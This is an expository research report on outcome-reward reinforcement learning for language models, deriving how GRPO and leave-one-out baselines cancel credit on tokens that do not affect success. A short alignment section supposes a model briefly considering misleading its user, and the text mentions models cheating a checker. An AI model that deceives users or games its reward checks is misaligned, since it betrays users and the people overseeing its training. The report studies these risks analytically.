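# Group-relative baselines and the cancellation of credit on tokens shared by correct and incorrect samples

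## The claim that outcome rewards credit every token

Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems and coding exercises. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far, and samples the next token from those probabilities. Researchers call this mapping from prefixes to probabilities the policy. During training, the policy writes several full answers, or completions, to the same prompt. A checker gives each completion a single reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make completions like the correct ones more probable.

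That mark, the outcome reward, covers the whole completion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with process rewards, which score intermediate steps. Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a checker exists, but they don't identify which step led to success or failure. A completion can run to thousands of tokens and may include pleasantries, repetitions and errors that a later step repairs. A common claim is that training on outcome rewards strengthens all of these whenever the final answer is right. The usual reply is that the same useless tokens also occur in failed completions, where they lose as much credit as they gained in correct ones, so most of the damage is noise from small samples.

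### From marks to updates

The building block of every algorithm discussed here is the score of a token: the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely at its prefix. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so a step in that direction also lowers the alternatives. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, multiplies the scores by the reward minus a number called the baseline. For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ of $T$ tokens with reward $r$ and baseline $b$, the parameters move by

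$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The factor $r-b$ is the advantage. The update makes the sampled tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting a baseline reduces the variance of the updates without changing their average.

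A convenient baseline comes from sampling a group of $G$ completions for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied the leave-one-out version, known as RLOO, to language models. Each completion's baseline is the mean reward of the others:

$$A_i \;=\; r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

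$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},\qquad
\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}).$$

The update on the right leaves out two safeguards, clipping and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Clipping cuts off a token's update once its probability has moved too far from its value when the policy sampled it. PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network of comparable size to estimate how promising each prefix is, which gives each token its own advantage. GRPO dropped that network to save memory and computation, so every token in a sample gets the same advantage.

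A small group shows the arithmetic. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and the policy writes four completions.

| Completion | Opening word | Working | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Okay" | 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| 2 | "So" | 425 − 24 = 401; notices the slip; 425 − 17 = 408 | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| 3 | "Okay" | 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |
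| 4 | "So" | 425 − 24 = 401 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |

The group's mean reward and standard deviation are both 1/2, so GRPO's advantages are plus and minus one. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other three completions. For a correct completion, one of those three is also correct, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Under either method, every token of completion 2 has the same positive weight, including the tokens of the false subtraction that the completion had to undo before it could reach the answer.

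### The claim in its holders' words

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, gave the claim its best-known form in October 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He imagined a hundred attempts at a math problem, three of which reach the right answer. In those three, he said, "every single token gets upweighted like, 'Do more of this.'" On his account, this includes the tokens from any wrong turns an attempt took before it found the solution. He described the method as "sucking supervision through a straw" because a minute or more of work yields one number, which the algorithm spreads over the entire attempt. A person who had solved the problem, he said, would instead review the work and sort the good parts from the bad.

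Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, formalised the observation as a theorem. Their proof assumes that the only reward arrives at the end of the completion, without discounting, so the reward still to come is $r_i$ at every position. The baseline depends only on the group, so subtracting it gives an advantage that does not vary with the position $t$. Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO distinguishes good completions from bad ones, but not good tokens from bad ones within a completion. They write that if a completion succeeds through one correct step in the middle, all of it gains equally, "including irrelevant preamble and filler". The theorem is sound, but it nearly restates the design, since *DeepSeekMath* had already set the advantage of every token in an output to the output's normalised reward.

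Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) earlier described the same feature as a division of the reward. In *RL in Name Only?*, they object to the usual formal model of the training, which assumes that the state is just the text so far and that the final reward is divided equally among all tokens. They argue that these assumptions together reduce a problem of sequential decisions to a single choice among whole completions, and that GRPO then becomes a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. The examples are the model's own completions, sorted by a checker, with the incorrect ones serving as examples to avoid. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K and the arithmetic game Countdown, they found that this kind of fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO. They also attribute the growing length of completions during training to the equal division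 of the reward.

Their description of the weights is accurate, and GRPO's factor $1/|y_i|$ does divide the reward among the tokens. It is less clear whether the simplification does harm. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that treating a completion as a single choice is natural when only finished texts earn a reward. In their experiments on human preferences, RLOO, which gives each completion one weight, beat PPO on every dataset and model they tested. The likeness to supervised fine-tuning also doesn't show that useless tokens gain probability. Fine-tuning on a fixed text raises the probability of its tokens because the data contains no alternatives to them. A policy that trains on its own samples also draws the alternatives, in proportion to their probabilities.

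The claim has since been extended to agents, which are models that call tools such as search engines or code interpreters over many steps. *TACO* (2026) objects that outcome rewards credit a tool call whenever the attempt ends correctly, whether or not the call contributed, and penalize correct early work whenever a later call spoils the answer. Both problems have more chances to occur in longer attempts. Still, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes outcome reward spread over the whole attempt as "the workhorse".

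### What is at stake for alignment

If the claim is right, models would learn to pad their reasoning and to make mistakes in order to correct them. Training could also reinforce harmful intentions, which is more serious. Suppose that a model, halfway through a coding task, writes that it could mislead its user, drops the idea, and then solves the task honestly. The idea didn't help solve the task, but if every token of a successful completion becomes more probable, training strengthens the idea each time it precedes a success. Developers could choose harmless tasks, use a checker that never errs, and still end up with a model more inclined to think about deception.

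This report uses "spurious reinforcement" to mean a rise in the probability of something that did not help to earn the reward. The term excludes cases where a model passes the check by cheating, because the cheating did earn the reward. The remedy in those cases is a better check, since assigning credit more finely would only strengthen the cheating faster.

### Equal weight does not mean that every token rises

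The claim conflates a token's weight with the change in its probability. RLOO and GRPO both give all tokens of a completion the same weight by construction, but it does not follow that all of them become more probable.

One reason is that failures also contribute to the update. Mishra and colleagues prove that the advantages in a group always sum to zero. In Karpathy's example of three successes in a hundred attempts, GRPO gives each success an advantage of about +5.69 and each failure about −0.18. The successes' advantages add up to +17.06 and the failures' to −17.06. If all hundred attempts open with the same phrase, the weights on that phrase cancel exactly. A wrong turn that appears in a third of the successes and a third of the failures also cancels, provided that it follows the same prefix each time.

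The same thing happens in the group of four. "Okay" opens one correct and one incorrect completion, and so does "So". Completions 2 and 4 are identical up to the false result 401, and over that stretch the push up from one meets an equal push down from the other. They part only afterwards, where completion 2 notices the slip and completion 4 stops, and there the update has a clear direction: it favours noticing. (GRPO's division by length disturbs this balance a little. Completion 2 is the longer of the two, so each of its tokens counts for less, and the false subtraction would in fact lose slightly.)

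Another reason is that tokens compete with each other, even among correct completions. Completions 1 and 2 are both correct, so their opening words, "Okay" and "So", both carry a weight of +1. But these words compete for the same position after the same prompt, so they cannot both gain at the other's expense. This matters for REINFORCE without a baseline, the algorithm that best fits Karpathy's description, because failures there have a weight of zero and nothing pushes their tokens down. A baseline does not change the average update, so whatever cancels on average with a baseline also cancels without one.

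Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, start from the same uniform weights as Mishra and colleagues but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They derive that with large groups, the average GRPO update is proportional to one that weights each token by how much it changed the chance of success. An irrelevant token, one whose choice at its prefix doesn't change that chance, would then gain nothing on average. Their derivation ignores clipping and the drift penalty. For finite groups, they note only that estimating the mean and standard deviation from the samples adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{G}$, so quadrupling the group size halves the error.

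### Bias, variance and the question for the evidence

How much of the claim is true depends on the difference between the average update and a single one, which coin tosses can illustrate. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times to estimate how often it lands heads, and counts seven heads. The estimate of 0.7 is wrong, but the next ten tosses may give 0.4, and over many repetitions the estimates scatter around the true value of 0.5. This scatter is called variance. Its typical size is about 0.16 with ten tosses and about 0.016 with a thousand. Now suppose that one toss in ten rolls under the table and the person always records it as heads. The estimates then centre on 0.55 however many tosses the person makes, and this error that remains in the average is called bias.

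Each group of samples gives a noisy estimate of the expected update, which is the average change over all the samples the policy might have drawn. In another draw for 17 × 24, both correct completions might begin with "Okay" and both wrong ones with "So". The update would then raise the probability of "Okay" even though the word had no effect on correctness. This spurious reinforcement is due to chance, and the next group may reverse it. If the expected update itself favoured "Okay", larger groups would only make the error more consistent.

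People who make the claim disagree about whether the problem is bias or variance. Karpathy predicts that every wrong step in a successful attempt will become more likely, which is a bias, but he calls the result noise. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026), which is about a model that reasons with a search engine, calls the problem "Outcome-Only Reward Bias in Multi-Step Reasoning" in an appendix heading. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead attributes the problem to variance. It splits a completion's advantage into the contribution of one token and the total contribution of all the others. For a token with little influence on the answer, the second part is far larger, so the token's update depends mostly on which other tokens happened to be sampled.

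If variance is what reinforces tokens that did not contribute to the reward, larger groups and more prompts should reduce the problem, although a policy that trains on its own samples may perpetuate an early chance increase. If the cause is bias, more data will not help, and habits that happen to accompany success will grow as training continues. We therefore need evidence on whether the expected update, in the algorithms developers actually run, makes these tokens more likely and, where it does not, whether the noise is large enough to do so anyway.

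## Theory: the expected update to a token that does not affect success

In the plain algorithm, the policy trains on its own fresh samples with no clipping. The expected update to a token then has a short exact formula, which we get by fixing one prefix and averaging over all the continuations the policy might write.

For example, one way to compute 17 × 24 is to start from 17 × 25 = 425 and subtract 17. In the group of four, completions 2 and 4 subtracted 24 instead. Suppose that after the prefix ending in "425 −", the policy writes "17" with probability 0.8 and "24" with probability 0.2. It reaches the right answer 90% of the time after "17" and 30% of the time after "24", when it has to correct the mistake later.

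$Q(s,a)$ is the probability of success after the policy writes token $a$ at prefix $s$ and samples the remaining tokens as usual. $V(s)$ is the probability of success before the policy picks its next token, which is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Here the policy picks "17" with probability 0.8 and "24" with probability 0.2, and $Q$ is 0.9 for "17" and 0.3 for "24", so $V = 0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3 = 0.78$. A token is irrelevant when $Q(s,a)=V(s)$.

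### The average push on one token

The derivation starts from the fact that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, whatever the parameters $\theta$ are. A token's score, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, equals $\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$. Averaging the scores over the tokens the policy might draw therefore gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

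If every token drawn at a prefix carried the same weight, the updates would cancel on average, because each token's gains when the policy draws it match its losses when the policy draws another token. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) bases the original proof for REINFORCE on this identity. One of the paper's two theorems covers a network that acts for several steps and receives a single reward at the end, as a policy does when it generates a completion.

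A logit $z_a$ is the raw number that the model computes for token $a$ before turning these numbers into probabilities, $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{z_a}/\sum_v e^{z_v}$. If the policy draws token $v$, the score's component on $z_a$ is $1-\pi(a\mid s)$ when $v$ is $a$ and $-\pi(a\mid s)$ otherwise. For example, if "24" has probability 0.2 and the weight is one, drawing "24" raises its logit by 0.8, and drawing "17" lowers the logit of "24" by 0.2. The learning rate, omitted here, scales both changes equally. When the policy nearly always writes a particular token, each draw of that token raises its logit only a little, while the rare draw of another token lowers it a lot.

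Now multiply by the reward and average over all draws. The policy draws $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ and then earns $Q(s,a)$ on average. The deduction of $\pi(a\mid s)$ applies to every draw, and the average reward over all draws is $V(s)$. The expected push on the logit of $a$ is therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[r\,(\mathbf 1[v=a]-\pi(a\mid s))\big]=\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\pi(a\mid s)\,V(s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big).$$

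*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the same expression with an extra factor for how often the policy visits the state, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves it again as a lemma. For completions, the extra factor is the probability that the policy generates the prefix.

An irrelevant token has $Q=V$, so its expected update is zero. The mistaken token "24" has an expected update of $0.2\times(0.3-0.78)=-0.096$. This is negative even though 30% of the completions containing the token succeed and each of those successes contributes a positive update.

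The formula penalises a mistake only to the extent that it lowers the chance of success. If the policy repaired the slip so reliably that it still reached 408 in 90% of cases, $Q$ would be 0.9 for both tokens and the expected update to the slip would be zero. If slipping led the policy to check its work and succeed more often than it does after "17", the slip would become more likely on average, which is the right result if the aim is to maximise reward. Karpathy's prediction that wrong turns in successful attempts become more likely is therefore right, on average, only for wrong turns that raise the chance of success.

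When the alternatives at a prefix differ in quality, a token's probability can drift even if its own logit gets no push, because the other logits move. Suppose a neutral token has probability 0.5, a good token has probability 0.1 and raises the chance of success by 0.4, and a bad token has probability 0.4 and lowers it by 0.1. The good token's logit rises by 0.04 and the bad token's falls by 0.04. Because the bad token is more common, it loses more probability than the good one gains, and the neutral token gains the difference. This drift can't last long, since $V$ rises as the good token becomes more common, and the neutral token then becomes worse than average. If all the alternatives are equally good, as with a choice between "Okay" and "So", there is no drift.

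In a real network, the logits at different prefixes share parameters, so an update at one position also changes token probabilities at others. The size of this effect has to be measured, but a position where the choice of token does not affect success contributes nothing to it on average, because the identity above holds for the whole parameter vector.

### The same average with any baseline or none

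Subtracting a baseline $b$ changes the expected update by $-b$ times the average score, and the average score is zero. The table below checks this for the slip by listing what the policy may do at "425 −" and how much each case contributes to the expected push on "24". Each contribution is the case's frequency times the weight times the change per unit of weight. The last column uses rewards of 10 for a wrong answer and 11 for a right one, an example from Grosse and Ba's lecture slides, *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20*.

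| Token and outcome | Frequency | Change per unit of weight | No baseline | Baseline 0.78 | Rewards 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24", correct | 0.06 | +0.8 | +0.048 | +0.011 | +0.528 |
| "24", incorrect | 0.14 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.087 | +1.120 |
| "17", correct | 0.72 | −0.2 | −0.144 | −0.032 | −1.584 |
| "17", incorrect | 0.08 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.012 | −0.160 |
| **Expected push on "24"** | | | **−0.096** | **−0.096** | **−0.096** |

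With rewards of 10 and 11, every token in every completion has a large positive weight, even in the failures, but the expected update to the slip is still −0.096. If failures get a reward of 0 and there is no baseline, they contribute nothing to the update, and the slip becomes less likely because many successes have "17" in its place.

A baseline does change when the cancellation happens. Without one, an irrelevant opening word such as "So" gains probability whenever a success begins with it and loses probability whenever a success begins with something else. These gains and losses balance only over many draws. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives failures a negative weight, so a failure that opens with "So" offsets a success that opens with "So" in the same update.

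Williams describes a simple case in which the difference decides the outcome. A unit chooses between two outputs, each of which earns a fixed positive reward. Without a baseline, each draw makes the drawn output more likely, so the unit wanders at random with a drift towards the better output and sometimes settles on the worse one. With any baseline between the two rewards, drawing the better output makes it more likely and drawing the worse one makes it less likely, so every step favors the better output. The average direction of the update is the same in both versions, and the random wandering is sampling noise.

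The same reasoning applies when comparing one weight for the whole completion with true token-by-token credit. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) lists several quantities that can multiply a token's score, including the total reward of the whole attempt, the value $Q(s,a)$, and the difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is the credit an ideal critic would assign. All of these give the same expected gradient, so uniform credit produces the same expected update as ideal credit, but with more variance. The difference $Q-V$ comes close to the lowest possible variance, which is why Schulman and colleagues train a value network to estimate it.

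In 1992, Williams wrote that the method works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", which is almost word for word the common claim. He was explaining why training was especially slow. The same article also proves that the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward.

Mishra and colleagues also derive an identity showing that a baseline depending only on the prefix adds no bias, a few steps before they conclude that a correct step reinforces the filler around it. Their conclusion describes the weights in one sample, while the identity describes the average. They contradict the identity when they discuss tasks with several turns, where they calculate a growing "bias" because GRPO subtracts the value of the prompt instead of the value of the current state, and because it counts rewards from earlier turns. But once the prefix is fixed, the earlier rewards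 and both values are fixed too, so by the identity they drop out of the expected update. The error they calculate is in the estimate of the advantage, and it adds variance to the update but no bias.

### The condition on the weights

The derivation works for any weight $w$, whether or not it is a reward minus a baseline. Repeating the steps gives

$$\text{expected push on } a=\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(\mathbb E[w\mid s,a]-\mathbb E[w\mid s]\big).$$

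The expected update to a token at a given prefix is zero when completions that continue the prefix with that token have the same average weight as all completions that pass through the prefix. For a token that does not affect success, this requires only that the weight, given the prefix, not depend on which token the policy drew. The weight may depend on the prompt, the text so far and the other completions in the group.

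Williams required the baseline to be independent of the output, given the input. Schulman and colleagues allow it to be any function of what came before the token. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also allow it to use information from after the token, as long as that information is independent of the token given the prefix. For example, an agent that searches the web may fail because the search engine was down. The baseline for the agent's earlier wording could take the outage into account, because the wording did not cause it. Mesnard and colleagues prove that such a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged and that the resulting advantages have no higher variance than with an ordinary baseline.

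Mesnard and colleagues explain the idea with a football match. Alice makes mistakes in a friendly game with strangers, but her partner Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. With a reward of +1 for a win, everything Alice did becomes more likely, including her mistakes, so the common claim is correct for this one match. Yet Mesnard and colleagues call this credit "unbiased in expectation", because in other matches Alice makes the same mistakes beside a weaker partner and loses. They propose a baseline that reflects how good Megan was, which would bring the credit for Alice's play close to zero even in the first match.

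A baseline that depends on the token can distort the update. Suppose the baseline is 0.9 after "17" and 0.3 after "24", matching the expected success rate after each. Both tokens then have an average weight of zero, so training no longer discourages the mistaken "24". If the baseline were lower after "So" than after "Thus", training would make "So" more likely even when neither word affects success. GRPO's division by completion length can violate the condition in a similar way when a word tends to lead to longer text, and so can clipping.

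The group's mean reward looks like a violation too, because it contains the completion's own reward, which depends on the tokens in it. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this by design. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, credit it to Kool, van Hoof and Welling's *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), which applied it to a model that plans routes for a travelling salesman. Write $b_i$ for the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards and $\bar r$ for the mean of all $G$. Then

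$$r_i-\bar r \;=\; r_i-\frac{r_i+(G-1)\,b_i}{G}\;=\;\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

The two advantages differ only by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. In the group of four, leave-one-out gave a correct completion +2/3, and subtracting the group's mean gives it 3/4 of that, or +1/2. Including a completion's own reward in the mean shrinks its advantage by the same proportion for every completion and every token. Han and Hu note that the learning rate absorbs this factor. The choice between the two baselines therefore makes no difference to irrelevant tokens.

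GRPO goes on to divide by the group's standard deviation, which also contains the completion's own reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, the result is again a constant factor. Let $\bar w_1$ be the average advantage of a correct completion to the prompt and $\bar w_0$ that of an incorrect one, where the average runs over what the other $G-1$ completions might do. Those others don't depend on which token this completion contains, so the average weight after token $a$ is $\bar w_0+(\bar w_1-\bar w_0)\,Q(s,a)$. Putting this into the general formula gives

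$$\text{expected push on } a=(\bar w_1-\bar w_0)\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big).$$

The factor $\bar w_1-\bar w_0$ is positive and is the same for every token in every completion to a given prompt. It is 1 without a baseline or with leave-one-out, $(G-1)/G$ with the group's mean, and about 1.6 for GRPO with groups of four on a prompt that the policy solves half the time. Under GRPO it varies with the difficulty of the prompt, so dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but it cannot raise the probability of an irrelevant token on average. Pang and Wang derived this proportionality for large groups. For right-or-wrong rewards it is exact at every group size, provided the update is not clipped or divided by length.

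### When completions share a prefix

The formulas so far concern averages over many draws. Part of the cancellation is exact even in a single group, because completions to the same prompt often begin alike. If several completions agree up to and including some token, the score of that token is the same vector in each of them. The update then depends only on the sum of their advantages. For $m$ completions with a mean reward of $\bar r_S$, in a group with a mean of $\bar r$, that sum is

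$$\sum_{i\in S}(r_i-\bar r)=m\,(\bar r_S-\bar r).$$

If all $G$ completions share the opening, $\bar r_S$ equals $\bar r$ and the sum is zero, as it was for a phrase that opens all hundred of Karpathy's attempts. If only some share it, the sum is the number that share it times the difference between their mean reward and the group's. For example, if four of eight completions are correct, a correct one has an advantage of +1/2 and an incorrect one −1/2. Suppose four of the eight begin with the same words, and three of those four are correct. The advantages on the shared words add up to 3/2 − 1/2 = +1, or 4 × (3/4 − 1/2). The shared words receive positive net credit because the completions that begin with them did better than the rest of the group. The one incorrect completion among the four reduces that credit from 3/2 to 1.

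*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) formalizes this arithmetic as a theorem. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a completion. Sullivan and Koller arrange a group's completions in a tree, where completions share a branch while their tokens agree and split where they differ. Each stretch of the tree receives a step reward equal to the mean final reward of the completions that pass through it. They prove that an algorithm that uses these step rewards to give each stretch its own advantage makes the same total update as GRPO. The proof assumes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and an average over all tokens in the group instead of a separate average for each completion.

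Their own example contradicts the claim that every token of a successful completion gains. Three of six completions begin with the tokens J, K, L. One of these earns a reward of 1, the other two earn 0, and the remaining three completions earn 0.5 each. The mean reward is 0.33 for the completions that begin with JKL and 0.42 for the whole group. The shared opening therefore gets an advantage of −0.22, counted once for each of the three completions, and becomes less likely even though the completion with the highest reward begins with it.

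The amount of text this mechanism affects depends on how much text completions share. Sullivan and Koller trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematical problems and built the tree for every group. With six completions per group, only 12 of 6,700 trees were flat, meaning that no subset of the completions shared anything beyond what all of them shared. With 36 per group, none of 1,100 trees was flat. These figures are weak evidence of extensive sharing, because two completions that begin with "Okay" in a group whose other members begin differently make a tree non-flat, even if they differ from the next word on and run for thousands of tokens. The proportion of tokens inside shared stretches is more informative, and it rose sharply as validation accuracy levelled off, since a policy that concentrates probability on fewer continuations produces the same text more often. The evidence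 comes from one small model and one dataset.

Sharing also gives credit to tokens that don't affect success. In the group of eight, the sum of +1 applies to every token the four completions share, including any filler after the word where these four diverged from the others. Nothing in this group offsets the increase in the filler's probability, because all four completions contain the same filler. The offset comes from other groups, where the policy takes the same good path but writes different filler, which receives the same positive sum. The step reward in the theorem estimates the chance of success from a few samples, and GRPO compares it with the average for the prompt, not with the value $V(s)$ at the point of choice.

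Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the factor $m$, since it multiplies the penalty on an opening like JKL that the best completion starts with. They tested this with a small language model that chose paths down a binary tree. One path earned +1, the other paths with the same first step earned −1, and all paths with the other first step earned +0.7. In all five runs, the model found the best path early in GRPO training and later stopped taking it. This follows from the formula for the expected push, because $Q$ measures how well the current policy does after a step, not how well it could do. If the policy still often strays from the best path after the right first step, the −1 rewards outweigh the +1.

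Their remedy divides each token's weight by the number of completions that share it. On this toy task, the policy took the best path about 75% of the time late in training, and on mathematical benchmarks the modified method beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, though often by less than the error margins. However, the average update to irrelevant tokens is no longer zero, because completions share common tokens more often, so the weight now depends on which token the policy drew. Suppose two completions pass through a promising prefix with an average advantage of +0.3 each, and the policy writes an irrelevant "Next" there with probability 0.9 and "Then" with probability 0.1. Without the division, neither word's logit changes on average. With it, the logit of "Next" falls by about 0.02 on average and that of "Then" rises by the same amount.

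### Common in successes and still without credit

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue roughly that directions appearing equally in positive and negative samples cancel, while directions more common in the better samples survive. In their formula, these directions are components of the gradient. A popular short version of the argument is that tokens found equally often in correct and incorrect completions cancel. This is easily read as a claim about how often a word occurs, and that claim is false.

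Suppose the policy solves a problem by method M or method N, each with probability 0.5. M succeeds 80% of the time and N 20%. The policy then begins its concluding sentence with "So" or "Thus", which does not affect the answer. It writes "So" 90% of the time after M and 10% after N.

"So" then occurs in 74% of the successes and only 26% of the failures. From these frequencies alone, one would expect training to reinforce it strongly. The baseline is the overall success rate of 0.5, so completions by M have an average advantage of +0.3 and completions by N an average of −0.3, whichever word they use. The expected update to the logit of "So" at each prefix is as follows.

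| Method before the word | Word drawn | Frequency at this prefix | Average advantage | Change per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | "So" | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.027 |
| M | "Thus" | 0.1 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.027 |
| N | "So" | 0.1 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.027 |
| N | "Thus" | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.027 |

After M, "So" nearly always carries a positive weight, and its many small gains exactly cancel its rare but large losses when "Thus" is sampled instead. After N, the signs are reversed and the sum is again zero. On average, training therefore does not change the choice of word after either prefix.

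The error can also go the other way. Suppose the policy sometimes writes "Check" after settling on a method, and that checking helps. With M it checks 25% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases, against 70% without the check. With N it checks 50% of the time and succeeds in 30% of those cases, against 20% without. "Check" then appears in 37.5% of both the successes and the failures, because the policy checks most often when it has chosen the worse method. By the rule of equal frequency, "Check" should get no push, but its expected push is $0.25\times(0.90-0.75)=+0.0375$ after M and $0.5\times(0.30-0.25)=+0.025$ after N. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each of two groups can vanish or reverse when the groups are pooled.

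Equal frequency in successes and failures is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a token to receive zero credit. The exact condition compares completions that have the same prefix. Han and Hu write the expected update as a sum, over positions, of the covariance between a token's score and the chance of success, taken separately at each prefix. A long prefix rarely occurs twice in practice, but it doesn't need to, because the average is over all the alternatives at that prefix, weighted by the probabilities the policy assigns them.

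A token can become more frequent in the policy's output as a whole even if its probability at a given prefix does not change. In the first example, the choice of method does receive credit. The expected push on M is $0.5\times(0.8-0.5)=+0.15$, so the policy uses M more often. The share of all completions that contain "So" rises from 50% at the start to 70% when the policy uses M three quarters of the time, and approaches 90% as M takes over completely. Word counts from before and after training would therefore show a large increase in a useless word, even though the old and new policies give "So" the same probability at the same place in a stored completion that uses M.

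The same applies to a model that briefly considers misleading its user. If the thought comes up mainly when the model reasons at length, and long reasoning solves more tasks, then training makes long reasoning more common, and the thought with it. Ideal per-token credit would not prevent this, because it would give the thought zero credit but still reinforce the long reasoning, as uniform credit already does on average.

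## Theory: the noise that finite groups leave, and how it builds up

An expected update of zero does not make any actual update zero. Take the choice between "Okay" and "So" as the first word of a completion. All samples in the group make this choice at the same prefix, the prompt. Let $q$ be the probability of "Okay" and $p$ the success rate, which is the same after either word. Write $u_i=1$ if completion $i$ opens with "Okay" and $u_i=0$ otherwise. With the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$, one group pushes the logit of "Okay" by

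$$X=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-b_i)(u_i-q)=\frac1{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)(u_i-\bar u).$$

The right-hand side is the sample covariance between reward and opening word. The true covariance is zero, but with eight completions and even odds on both word and reward, the sample covariance is exactly zero only about one time in eight.

### The noise from one group

Han and Hu derive exact variances for estimates of this kind. When the word has no effect on the reward, their formulas reduce to

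$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{leave-one-out}}=\frac{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}{G-1},\qquad
\operatorname{Var}_{\text{no baseline}}=\frac{p\,q(1-q)}{G}.$$

For $G=8$ and $p=q=0.5$, the standard deviation is about 0.094 with the baseline and 0.125 without it.

For comparison, suppose that "Okay" did help a little, so that completions opening with it succeed 2 percentage points more often than those opening with "So". If the two words are equally likely, $Q-V$ is 0.01 for "Okay" and its expected push is $0.5\times0.01=0.005$. The noise from one group is 19 times as large. Averaging over $N$ groups divides the noise by $\sqrt N$, so it takes about 360 groups, or 2,900 completions, for the noise to shrink to the size of the expected push. The table repeats the calculation for an easy and a hard prompt.

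| Success rate | Noise, no baseline | Noise, leave-one-out | Groups needed, no baseline | Groups needed, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.168 | 0.057 | 1,125 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 625 | 357 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 125 | 129 |

The baseline reduces variance greatly on easy prompts but little on hard ones. Without it, nearly every completion to an easy prompt raises the probability of its own tokens with full weight. On a hard prompt, most rewards are already zero, so there is little to subtract. The ratio of the variance with the baseline to the variance without it is $(1-p)G/(G-1)$, which exceeds one when $p$ is below $1/G$. In that range the baseline slightly increases the variance, because the mean is estimated from a few samples and the estimate adds its own error. In Karpathy's example, with three successes in a hundred attempts, the baseline removes only about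 2% of the variance.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives lopsided prompts a larger share of the total noise. In any group that contains both outcomes, the squared advantages add up to $G$, so the noise on an irrelevant choice has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/G}$, or 0.177 in the example, however hard the prompt is. The signal grows by nearly the same factor as the noise, so the number of groups needed hardly changes.

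Measurements on language models agree with the arithmetic. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the error of the whole gradient with no baseline, the group's baseline, and an oracle baseline. The error was largest without a baseline in every setting. With eight completions per group, the error with the group's baseline was already close to the error with the oracle. At this group size, the formula predicts that the variance for an irrelevant choice is 14% higher (a ratio of 8/7) than it would be with the true success rate as the baseline.

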